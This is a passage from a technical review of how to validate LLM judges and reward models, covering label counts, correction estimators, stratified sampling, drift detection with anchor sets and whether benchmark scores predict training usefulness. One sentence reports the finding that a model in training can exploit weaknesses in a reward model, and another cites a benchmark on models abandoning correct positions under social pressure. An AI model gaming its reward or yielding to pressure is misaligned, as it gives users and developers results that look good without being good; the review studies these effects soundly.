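A result above the cut-off doesn't show that agreement has held up, either. If agreement had fallen to 80%, a check with 91 labels would miss the fall more than 60% of the time. Reporting the agreement on the pool sample with its interval is more informative and doesn't require the old 85%. With 100 labels, the margin is about 7 points either way. Sixteen labels were enough to improve Afrin and Shihab's probability maps, but would measure agreement only to within about 17 points. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), even a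 perfect result on a small sample proves little. A judge that matches people on 30 out of 30 answers could still have a true agreement of about 90%.

Measuring sensitivity and specificity takes more labels than measuring agreement, because each is calculated from only part of the sample. If 15% of the pool's answers are bad and the judge marks about 70% of those as failing, measuring its specificity to within 10 points takes about 80 bad answers. Finding that many in a random sample would take about 540 labels.

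### Using the labels to estimate quality

The team can also use its labels from the pool to estimate the share of good answers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes this as two-stage sampling. The judge rates all N answers in the pool, and then people rate a random selection of them. Kim uses the doubly robust estimator from the previous section to combine the two sets of ratings. The team knows the weights exactly because it chose how to sample, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

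Let n* be the number of labels that the team would need without a judge, and R² the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number it needs with a judge:

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²)).

With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 judged answers, 65 labels combined with the judge give an estimate as precise as 200 labels alone. Judging ten times as many answers would hardly help, because n can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. The judge from the even set of 300 labels, with a J of 0.70, has an R² of about 0.49, so the team would need about 100 labels instead of 200. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the gain became worthwhile at an R² of about 0.4, where adding the judge improved precision as much as having 1.5 times as many labels. The team has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and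 if the pilot overestimates it, the team will collect too few labels.

The Rogan–Gladen correction generally needs more. Lee and colleagues give an example with a very large pool and a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a pass rate of 30%. They find that about 200 labels produce a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected share of good answers in this example is (0.3 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0, and their method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. If the same judge passed 60% of the pool, which corresponds to a true share of 50%, the interval from 200 labels would be about 18 points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points would take the following numbers of labels:

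| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 640 |
| Human labels from the pool, without a judge | 380 |
| Original prediction-powered correction | 290 |
| PPI++ | 240 |

In this case, the team would do better to ignore the judge than to use it with Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusion for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena. If half of the answers are good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini met Lee and colleagues' condition for beating human labels alone on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers. Rogan–Gladen can also help when a team reuses one set of labels for many pools, provided the judge's error rates are the same in all of them.

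Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing the labels between good and bad answers, which makes the Rogan–Gladen interval as short as possible:

number of bad answers ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1)) × number of good answers,

where p is the judge's pass rate on the pool, q0 its specificity and q1 its sensitivity. For the judge above, a pass rate of 30% gives a ratio of about 4, so 160 of 200 labels should go to bad answers. Most of the pool is bad in that case, so errors in the specificity matter most. At a pass rate of 60%, the rule gives 107 bad answers and 93 good ones, which is almost an equal split. The rule is an approximation for accurate judges, and Lee and colleagues suggest starting with 10 labels of each kind to estimate the error rates.

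Nobody knows which answers are bad until people have labelled them. The team can't just pick more of the answers that the judge failed, because that sample would contain too many of the good answers that the judge wrongly failed. Sensitivity would come out too low and specificity too high. The team would have to keep sampling at random until it had enough good and bad answers, or use weights to correct for the selection.

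### When failures are rare

A team can use the judge's verdicts to choose which items to label when it wants to estimate how common failures are. With stratified sampling, it divides the pool into groups by verdict, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by the groups' known sizes.

Suppose the judge looks for dangerous advice and flags 400 of the 20,000 answers, or 2%. People then label 150 flagged answers and 150 unflagged ones.

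| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the pool | 400 | 19,600 |
| Answers labelled | 150 | 150 |
| Failures that people found | 90 (60%) | 3 (2%) |
| Estimated failures in the pool | 240 | 392 |
| Pool answers that each label represents | 2.7 | 131 |

The estimated total is 632 failures, or 3.2% of the pool. By this estimate, the judge misses 62% of the failures, even though it agrees with people on about 97% of all answers. Without the weights, the estimated failure rate from the 300 labels would be 31%.

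Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the three failures in the unflagged group. Each represents 131 answers, so finding one more or one fewer would change the pool's estimated failure rate by 0.65 percentage points. The 95% interval for the failure rate among unflagged answers is about 0.4% to 5.7%, which puts the rate for the whole pool between about 1.6% and 6.8%, so the judge's figure of 2% could still be right. The flagged answers account for less than 1% of the variance, so labelling all 400 of them would barely narrow the interval.

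An equal split estimates the failure rate slightly less precisely than a simple random sample. With 300 labels, the margin of error is about 2.2 points for the equal split, 2.0 for a random sample and 1.7 for the best split, which has about 20 flagged answers and 280 unflagged ones. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 720 unflagged answers. The equal split is still useful if the team also wants to know how often a flag is right, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about six flagged answers.

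Stratified sampling saves fewer labels when it only exploits differences in how well the judge predicts them. Kim considers two groups of 500 answers, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 labels used without a judge, the best plan uses 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%.

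### Checking an old correction on a new system

A team that releases a new chatbot every month may not want to label hundreds of answers each time. Landesberg and Narayan designed Causal Judge Evaluation so that a team can learn a correction from one system's answers and then only has to check it on the others.

The method first fits a map from the judge's score to the expected human rating, using labelled answers from a base system. The map never decreases, so a higher judge score can't lead to a lower predicted rating. A second version also uses the answer's length. The residual of a labelled answer is its human rating minus its predicted rating. For a system with labels, the method adds the average residual to the average predicted rating of all answers. This is the doubly robust estimate from the previous section with equal weights.

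The method calculates each labelled answer's residual using a map fitted without that answer, because a map fitted to that answer's label would make the residual look too small. To get an interval, it repeatedly resamples the queries and refits the map, so that the interval reflects the uncertainty in the map.

Suppose the team applies the old map to a new chatbot without using any labels for it. The error in the chatbot's estimated average is its mean residual. In a transport audit, the team labels a small sample of the new chatbot's answers and tests whether their mean residual is zero. If the map predicts an average rating of 0.70 for 100 sampled answers but people give them 0.62, the mean residual is −0.08. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.025. The mean residual is then 3.2 standard errors below zero, so the chatbot fails the audit. The team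 should then refit the map with labels from the new chatbot, or not report an absolute score for it.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. With the same standard deviation, 50 labels give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.10, and 200 labels give the same chance of detecting an error of 0.05. Many competing chatbots differ by less than 0.05, so a small measured difference between them may not be reliable even if the judge passes the audit.

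They tested the method on 4,961 queries from Chatbot Arena, and five systems answered each one. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the deliberately unhelpful setup described earlier. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the ratings that people would normally give.

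The correction improved the scores much more than the ranking. On average, the raw judge ordered 91% of system pairs correctly, and the corrected judge 94%. The typical error in a system's score, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.083 to about 0.025. The 95% intervals from raw scores never contained the true value, while those from the full method contained it about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored the uncertainty in the map contained it only 15% to 52% of the time.

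Three of the four new systems passed the audit. The unhelpful one failed, with a mean residual of −0.31. The audit can therefore detect a very large error, but a few dozen labels would reveal an error of that size. A smaller test on programming tasks, with unit tests supplying the true labels, is closer to ordinary use. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the mean residual was −0.065, which was also statistically significant.

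The audit checks only the average. If the map overrates a chatbot's long answers and underrates its short ones by the same total amount, the chatbot passes even though both groups' scores are wrong. Landesberg and Narayan suggest separate tests for important subgroups or for different ranges of the judge's score, but each test needs its own labels.

With ratings for 5% of the base system's answers, the method cost 14 times less than having GPT-5 rate everything and ranked 99% of pairs correctly. That cost doesn't include the audits. Four audits of 50 to 200 answers each would add 200 to 800 labels to the roughly 250 the map needs. GPT-5 labels cost a fraction of a cent each, but with human raters the audits could cost more than the map. A team that has paid for the audits may as well use the labels to correct each system's score by its average residual, not only to decide whether the old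 map is acceptable.

Using GPT-5's ratings in place of human ratings probably also made the task easier. GPT-5 and the judge come from the same company and may share preferences, and any mistake that both make counts as a correct judgment. GPT-5 also applies a single standard, whereas human raters differ from one another. The experiment shows that the statistics work when one model predicts another's ratings, but it doesn't show how often a map learned from human ratings would remain accurate for a new chatbot.

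### Has the chatbot changed, or the judge?

If the judge's average score falls from one week to the next, the chatbot may have become worse, or the judge's provider may have updated the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes by using a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals while scoring new answers. A change in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors changes, the judge must have changed.

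Checking the gap after every new score creates many chances for a false alarm. Li found that an ordinary significance test, repeated on a rolling window, raised an alarm on 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Li's own test works like a series of bets that the judge has become stricter or more lenient. Each answer gets five ratings, and each rating has one stake for each direction, so there are ten stakes. Each stake starts at 1, and the test raises an alarm if any of them reaches 100. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected value of each stake stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The chance of a false alarm across all ten is therefore at most 10%, however long the test runs.

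A second test checks the scores of new answers for a fall in quality. If only this test raises an alarm, the method attributes the fall to the chatbot. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of answers after the second test does, the method attributes the change to the judge. This waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, which may set off the second test before the anchors raise an alarm.

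Li tried the method on two real changes to a judge, using 60 simulated streams for each condition. The first change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams of each kind. Even with 200 anchors, the median delay before detection was about 500 answers.

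The second change was a stricter prompt, which is a harder test because it makes the chatbot look worse. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in every stream of summaries. In a separate simulation with too few anchors, it attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 streams where only the judge had changed.

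When both the chatbot and the judge change, the method reports only the judge's change, so the team has to fix the judge before it can assess the chatbot. The anchors can also go out of date if people's standards change. They contain no answers from a new chatbot, so they can't show whether an unchanged judge is more lenient towards that chatbot's style. A team therefore needs anchors to detect a change in the judge, and fresh labels from the pool to check how well the judge handles new answers.

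### How published evaluations chose their labelled answers

Few published evaluations draw a random sample across all the systems they score. The medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) comes close for the systems it covers. Two groups of physicians each graded the same 11 models' answers to the same 250 cases, using up to 30 criteria per answer. Each group made 82,500 decisions, enough to examine the grading of each model separately. Most teams couldn't afford this much grading, but they could use the same design with fewer cases.

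HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has a large validation set that covers only some of its criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 combinations of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. These judgments use only 34 criteria, which apply across many conversations. HealthBench also grades answers against criteria written for a single case, and the validation set can't show how well the judge applies those. Most combinations were judged by only two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all combinations. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal much room for improvement.

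*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted HealthBench's cases and criteria to Japanese medicine and collected new judgments from Japanese physicians instead of relying on the original labels. Two physicians who hadn't written the case graded each answer independently, and they agreed on 75.6% of the criteria both graded. The resulting 997 judgments fit the new criteria and come from the intended raters. But they cover only one existing answer for each of 77 cases, while the benchmark scores 18 models, so they can't show whether the judge grades those models by the same standard.

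*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has the largest mismatch between the answers used to validate its judge and the answers the judge grades. It asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and the judge checked each attempt against a detailed list of criteria. To validate the judge, experts graded partial reproductions of five papers, one of them from a separate development set. These reproductions were written from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code, which the agents were not allowed to use, and none came from the agents under test. The judge, o3-mini, scored 0.83 on F1, which combines the share of its passes that are correct with the share of met criteria that it passes.

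The judge's error rates were probably different on the agents' own attempts than on the validation set. Some agents scored only 2.6% to 4.1%, which would be impossible if the judge had wrongly passed even a tenth of the criteria they failed to meet. Most agents often stopped early, and unmet criteria are easy to spot in an unfinished attempt. The best agents' longer attempts may have been much harder to judge, but the validation set can't show whether they were. The choice of answers was understandable, since grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours. Even so, grading a few of the agents' own attempts on a random selection of criteria would have tested the judge on the right kind of answer and taken less time per attempt.

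Smaller evaluations can at least include every system in the sample. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models abandon a correct position under pressure, had people label 152 answers chosen to cover all the models and outcomes. Because the sample balances the outcomes, its raw agreement must be weighted to represent the whole pool. Two people each labelled the same 30 answers, and their kappa with each other was 0.395, no higher than the judge's kappa with either of them. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer help beyond what a user asked for, had only about four labelled items for each combination of model and situation. The paper acknowledges that this is too few to measure agreement for each model, and claims only that the judge is accurate enough to compare overall pass rates. Even that comparison assumes that the judge treats the models alike, and four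 items per combination are too few to confirm this.

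## When is an unrepresentative benchmark the right one?

A random sample from the pool is the right set for estimating a judge's error on that pool, but it can be an inefficient way to choose between judges. Suppose 90% of the pool is easy and two candidate judges make no mistakes on the easy items. On the hard items, one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%. A random sample of 300 items contains only about 30 hard ones, and both judges get the rest right. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the better judge comes out ahead only about four times in five. On 300 hard items, it would come out ahead more than 99% of the time.

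There may also be no single pool to match. A company might use one judge for both customer support and coding, and the developer of a public benchmark can't know which pools its users have. Pools also change as chatbots improve. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *IF-RewardBench* that judges were worse at ranking answers from stronger models, so a sample of this year's answers may be easier to judge than next year's pool.

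### When hard items favour the wrong judge

Choosing between judges on hard items alone is safe only if they do about equally well on the easy ones, and judges A and B below do not.

| Judge | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items | Accuracy on a pool that is 90% easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.907 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.924 |

A's accuracy on the pool is 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.907. A would outscore B almost every time on a benchmark of 300 hard items, although B is the better judge for this pool. Over 20,000 answers, choosing A would produce about 340 more wrong verdicts. Labelling more hard items would make the team more confident in the wrong choice. A becomes the better judge when more than 23% of the pool is hard, because its 10-point lead on hard items then outweighs its 3-point deficit on easy ones.

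*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports a similar reversal among real judges. Five models judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had voted. Haiku and Flash-Lite, two low-cost models, agreed with the votes more closely than Anthropic's larger Opus and Sonnet models. Norman and colleagues had found an Opus model among the best judges on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct. A team that used JudgeBench to choose a judge for predicting what users like might therefore pay more for a worse judge.

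The judges in this study also differed greatly in how well they ranked the nine chatbots. Two judges each disagreed with people on the order of only 2 of the 36 pairs of chatbots, while another disagreed on 15. But agreement on individual votes was low, with a median kappa of 0.22, so none of these judges reliably predicted a single vote.

### Benchmarks that expose particular failures

Some benchmarks contain items designed to provoke a particular mistake. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a wrong one and varies their style. The correct answer is more elaborate in the easy pairs, and the wrong one is more elaborate in the hard pairs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested four fast "System-1" judges on all 11,943 pairs. They were 9 to 17 points less accurate on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, so an elaborate style evidently influences their verdicts. How many mistakes this causes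 in a particular pool depends on how often the worse answer is the more elaborate one, which the gap doesn't measure.

*RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of long conversations in which one is clearly worse, and uses a strict scoring rule to exclude lucky guesses. The Elo ratings of its 21 judges spanned nearly 1,200 points, a range wide enough to separate strong judges from weak ones. *RankJudge* also found that weaker judges had particular trouble with some types of failure, which an overall agreement rate would hide.

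### The first attempt to predict usefulness

Developers also use judges to improve models. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a question and the judge picks one. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains a model to write answers that get high scores from the judge. The judge is often a reward model, a model fine-tuned on preferences to give each answer a number. A general benchmark is a good way to choose a judge if judges that score high on it tend to produce good results in these uses.

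In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark. They had nine reward models pick better and worse answers to 8,000 prompts, then used direct preference optimization to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's picks. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and three unmodified models. Four of the nine copies did no better than the original Llama.

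The benchmark's scores correlated with the results at 0.77. That is encouraging, but with nine reward models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The study also compared many measures in many categories, and the highest of many correlations will look strong partly by chance. Scores on the first RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results.

The most useful measure was the share of individual human votes that a reward model matched. Its accuracy in ranking 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the results, so a judge that produces a good leaderboard may still be a poor guide for training. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the results better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the model being trained can exploit any weakness in the reward model. If so, a benchmark for this purpose should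 thoroughly test even the types of query that are rare in the pool.

### RewardBench 2 and a high score that misled

The first RewardBench had become too easy, and developers may have tuned their models to it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *RewardEval*, introduced a harder successor. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are real user queries that earlier benchmarks hadn't used. In most items, the judge has to pick the one correct answer out of four.

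Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version, probably in part because the format requires the judge to pick one correct answer over three wrong ones. A judge that prefers a correct answer to a single wrong one 90% of the time would pick it over all three only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its mistakes were independent. Newer models also score higher on the benchmark. The best score in the original paper was 77.2%, while *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports 88.5% for Opus with reasoning on a sample of 300 items.

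Malik and colleagues first tested whether the benchmark's scores predict success in best-of-16 selection. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and 113 reward models each picked one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. They used a weak model to write the answers because stronger models' answers to a question were too often all correct. Choosing well improves the results less when a strong chatbot writes the answers, and the benchmark may predict that improvement less well.

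They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning. Before training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows five of the 17 reward models. Its two results columns cover different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
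| Built from Tulu 8B SFT, two sets of training data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built from Tulu 8B SFT, one set | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| The same, trained for longer | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built from Tulu 8B SFT, preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, but a model trained with it barely improved. The best result after training came from a reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark.

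Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is +0.72. Malik and colleagues made three of these models bad on purpose by training them on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark could identify a useless reward model, but choosing the top scorer among the others would have been a mistake.

Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the reward model and the model in training. Results were worst when the reward model was built from a different model family, and somewhat better when only its training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. A reward model from a different family could still choose well among the answers in the best-of-16 test, which also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The evidence is limited to five mismatched reward models and one trained model. But the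 same five also scored well on RM-Bench and the first RewardBench, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of using that reward model as it is.

### Hard items in the right format

IF-RewardBench tests whether judges can tell how well an answer follows detailed instructions. People checked 6,011 answers to 842 complex instructions against a list of requirements. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. The judge ranks several answers by the same model, as it would in best-of-N selection. Gemini 3 Pro's rankings correlated at 0.61 with the correct order, compared with 0.76 for people's rankings.

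Wen and colleagues tested whether IF-RewardBench predicts a judge's usefulness by having 15 judges choose the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions from a chat platform. The judges' IF-RewardBench scores for assessing answers as a whole ranked 96 of the 105 pairs of judges in the same order as this test. Scores on three other benchmarks, including the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, matched the test's order for 83 to 85 pairs. Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match, was about 0.83 for IF-RewardBench and 0.58 to 0.63 for the others.

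The answers each judge chose in this test met between 80% and 86% of the requirements on average, a range narrow enough that, with 300 instructions, some of the ranking is noise. The test also used the same 16 models to write answers and the same labelling procedure as IF-RewardBench, which favoured that benchmark and may well be why it predicted the results so closely. IF-RewardBench's instructions are harder than typical ones, but the judge's task and the labelling standard match the intended use.

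### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that a judge's less accurate scores can be more useful for training, even when the task stays the same. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings led to the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings where the study measured its accuracy.

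The likely reason is that the training method compares eight answers to the same question and trains the model on the differences between their scores. If all eight get the same score, the question contributes nothing to training. Ratings produced fewer ties than true/false verdicts, so more questions contributed.

This is modest evidence of a divergence. Ten wins out of 16 is close to the eight expected by chance, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. When Zhang and colleagues changed other parts of the procedure, accuracy and usefulness moved together. Both tended to improve when the judge explained its verdict afterwards instead of beforehand, and to fall when it checked all the criteria at once. The reference labels came from a vote among three other models, so the study didn't test agreement with people.

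The study gives a clearer example of one judge helping in one use and hurting in another. When the judges chose among complete answers, their choices were better than a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 points with 40. But when GPT-OSS-20B chose among unfinished answers as Llama 3.1 8B wrote them, Llama's score on science questions fell from 55.1 to 40.5 in the smallest search.

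*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure of reward models because it treats every mistake as equally harmful. Overrating a terrible answer, for example, does no damage if the model in training never writes such an answer. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with training results, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checked the judge's reasons. However, the accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, so the differences between them could hardly predict much.

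*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 judge set-ups on 931 recorded runs of smartphone-operating agents, which people had labelled as successes or failures. A set-up's accuracy was a good predictor of how well it ranked the agents, with a correlation of 0.89. Some of that correlation is automatic, because both numbers come from the same runs.

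Wang and colleagues' training experiment is more independent evidence. They trained an agent four times, using either a rule-based checker or one of three judges to decide whether it had succeeded. With the checker, which was 94.6% accurate, the agent's best success rate was 54.6%. With the judges, which were 92.2%, 88.8% and 88.8% accurate, it was 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9% respectively. Four runs are few, but Wang and colleagues had measured accuracy on the same family of tasks that the agent trained on, which was not possible with Malik and colleagues' general benchmark.

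### One set for choosing a judge, another for reporting its error

A team choosing between judges A and B can build a hard set from its own pool by running both on all 20,000 answers and having people label only answers on which their verdicts differ. With pass/fail verdicts, exactly one judge is right about each of these answers. Labelling answers on which the judges agree would not help the team choose, because those answers can't affect which judge is more accurate.

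If their mistakes are independent, A and B disagree on 14% of the pool, or about 2,800 answers, and B is right on 56% of those. With 200 labels drawn at random from the disagreements, the team would choose B about 96% of the time. It would need about 1,400 labels from the whole pool to do as well. Sampling from the disagreements works for this pool because it measures both B's small advantage on the many easy items and A's larger advantage on the few hard ones.

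The same 200 labels would give a very misleading estimate of B's error rate. B is right on only 56% of the disagreements, compared with 92% of the pool, and the set omits every answer that both judges got wrong. The team needs a second set drawn at random from the whole pool, and another 200 labels would be enough to estimate B's accuracy to within about 4 points. The team should not use this second set to choose between the judges, because the winner's score on it would then tend to be too high.

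A general hard benchmark can provide a shortlist when there are dozens of candidate judges or several pools. Reporting accuracy separately for easy and hard items makes the benchmark more useful, because each team can then reweight the results to fit its own pool.

*Metric Match* (2026) aims to reduce the number of human labels needed to measure a judge's reliability. It uses labels from other models to find a subset that should represent the whole pool, and people label only that subset. The paper proves that this beats random selection if agreement between models ranks the possible subsets in the same order as agreement with people would. Random selection doesn't need that assumption. *Metric Match* explicitly does not address which judge is best, a question that calls for a different set of labels.

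## Do fine-tuned judges carry over to new data as well as general-purpose ones?

A team that has collected several thousand judgments can use them to train a small judge instead of prompting a large general-purpose model. On items that resemble its training data, the small judge often does about as well as a much larger model. It tends to do worse than the larger model when the task format changes or when the wrong answer is better written. Its performance drops less on answers from newer chatbots, and untuned models drop by about the same amount on those answers.

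### What a judge can learn besides quality

According to Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, developers of fine-tuned judges usually collect questions, answers and judgments, and write a fixed prompt that asks the judge either to choose between two answers or to score one. They then train a model to produce the recorded judgment from the filled-in prompt. The judgments often come from a stronger model. For example, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, took 105,000 questions, collected answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score pairs of answers and explain the scores.

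In both supervised and preference training, the judge can learn anything that helps predict the verdicts, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

Length is a common example. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of short stories from a Reddit forum and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. In 65% of the pairs, the winner was the longer story. A small judge they trained without correcting this imbalance usually chose the longer story, and its accuracy on a length-balanced test levelled off at 70%.

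Fine-tuned judges also adapt to the prompt format they were trained on. Zhu and colleagues trained one version of their judge on 3,500 examples without reference answers, and it agreed with GPT-4 on 76% of test pairs. When the test prompts included a reference answer, which should have made the task easier, agreement fell to 73% and the judge more strongly favoured whichever answer came first. A version trained with references reached 80% on the same prompts. Training on both kinds of example avoided this drop, with 77% agreement without references and 80% with them.

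A judge can also learn the biases in its training labels. JudgeLM's main test counts GPT-4's verdicts as correct, so a high score shows that JudgeLM closely matches GPT-4, including its mistakes.

A fine-tuned judge can score well on held-out data by relying on a clue that also appears in its training data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, to find the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong. Each was trained twice, and both times it found the labelled step in at least 310 of 311 held-out records. The study then let the task continue past the error, without changing the error itself. The fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the untuned 8-billion-parameter model, which had started at about 50%, lost only 4.5. The fine-tuned judges had come to depend on where the reasoning in a record stopped,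 although they weren't simply choosing the last step.

### Four early judges on each other's tests

Huang and colleagues tested four published judges, all built on open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The judges' developers had mostly tested them on data that resembled their training data. On those tests, three of the judges came fairly close to GPT-4. JudgeLM-7B was right on 82% of items and GPT-4 on 84%. The figures were 69% and 76% for PandaLM, and 54% and 57% for Auto-J. The fourth judge, Prometheus, scores single answers, and its scores correlated with the labels at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.

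The results were much worse on other tests, as the accuracy of JudgeLM-7B shows.

| Test | JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test | 82% | 84% |
| PandaLM's test, with human labels | 68% | 76% |
| MT-Bench, conversations with several turns | 49% | 67% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 62% | 94% |
| LLMBar, four sets of misleading pairs | 23% to 47% | 64% to 77% |

In the misleading pairs, the wrong answer is more fluent or more detailed than the right one. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a judge with 23% accuracy must be favoring some feature of the wrong answers, most likely their fluency or detail. The drop on PandaLM's test is weaker evidence, because JudgeLM-7B did almost as well there as PandaLM itself, and Auto-J did better than both, with 72%.

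A change of format could sharply lower a judge's accuracy. Prometheus was right on 54% of JudgeLM's test when it scored each answer separately and the higher score won, but on only 25% when it had to choose between two answers directly.

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, a program that sorts inputs into the categories of its training data and can do little else. To test this, they trained three new judges on each of the four training sets. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model that wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a simple layer that returns only a category or a number. The third was DeBERTa, an older kind of model, about 20 times smaller, that classifies text but doesn't write it.

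| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing its verdict | 82% | 72% | 48% | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, as a classifier | 82% | 71% | 47% | 0.85 |
| DeBERTa | 81% | 72% | 32% | 0.84 |

The small classifier matched the large model on three of the four tests. It fell short on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the items exceed its 512-token limit. The three judges also agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4. So the larger model's ability to reason and write added almost nothing on data like the training set.

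That doesn't prove that the large model had lost those abilities, since any good learners trained on the same labels will give similar verdicts on similar items. Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept to their old output format. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%, although GPT-4 also lost 11 points. But Auto-J kept some ability to follow new instructions, since a prompt about safety raised its accuracy on a safety benchmark from 72% to 87%.

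The comparison with GPT-4 also mixes the effect of fine-tuning with that of size. GPT-4 is far stronger than any of the four judges' base models and would probably have beaten them on new tasks whether or not they were fine-tuned. The untuned base models were hardly usable as judges. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Vicuna-13B failed to return a usable pair of scores for 77% of questions. The results show that a small fine-tuned judge of 2023 could not replace GPT-4, but they don't show that fine-tuning made small models worse at judging new material.

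*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) also finds most specialised judges too limited for general use. Its tests included Prometheus 2, a successor to one of these four judges.

### JudgeLM's own tests on new data

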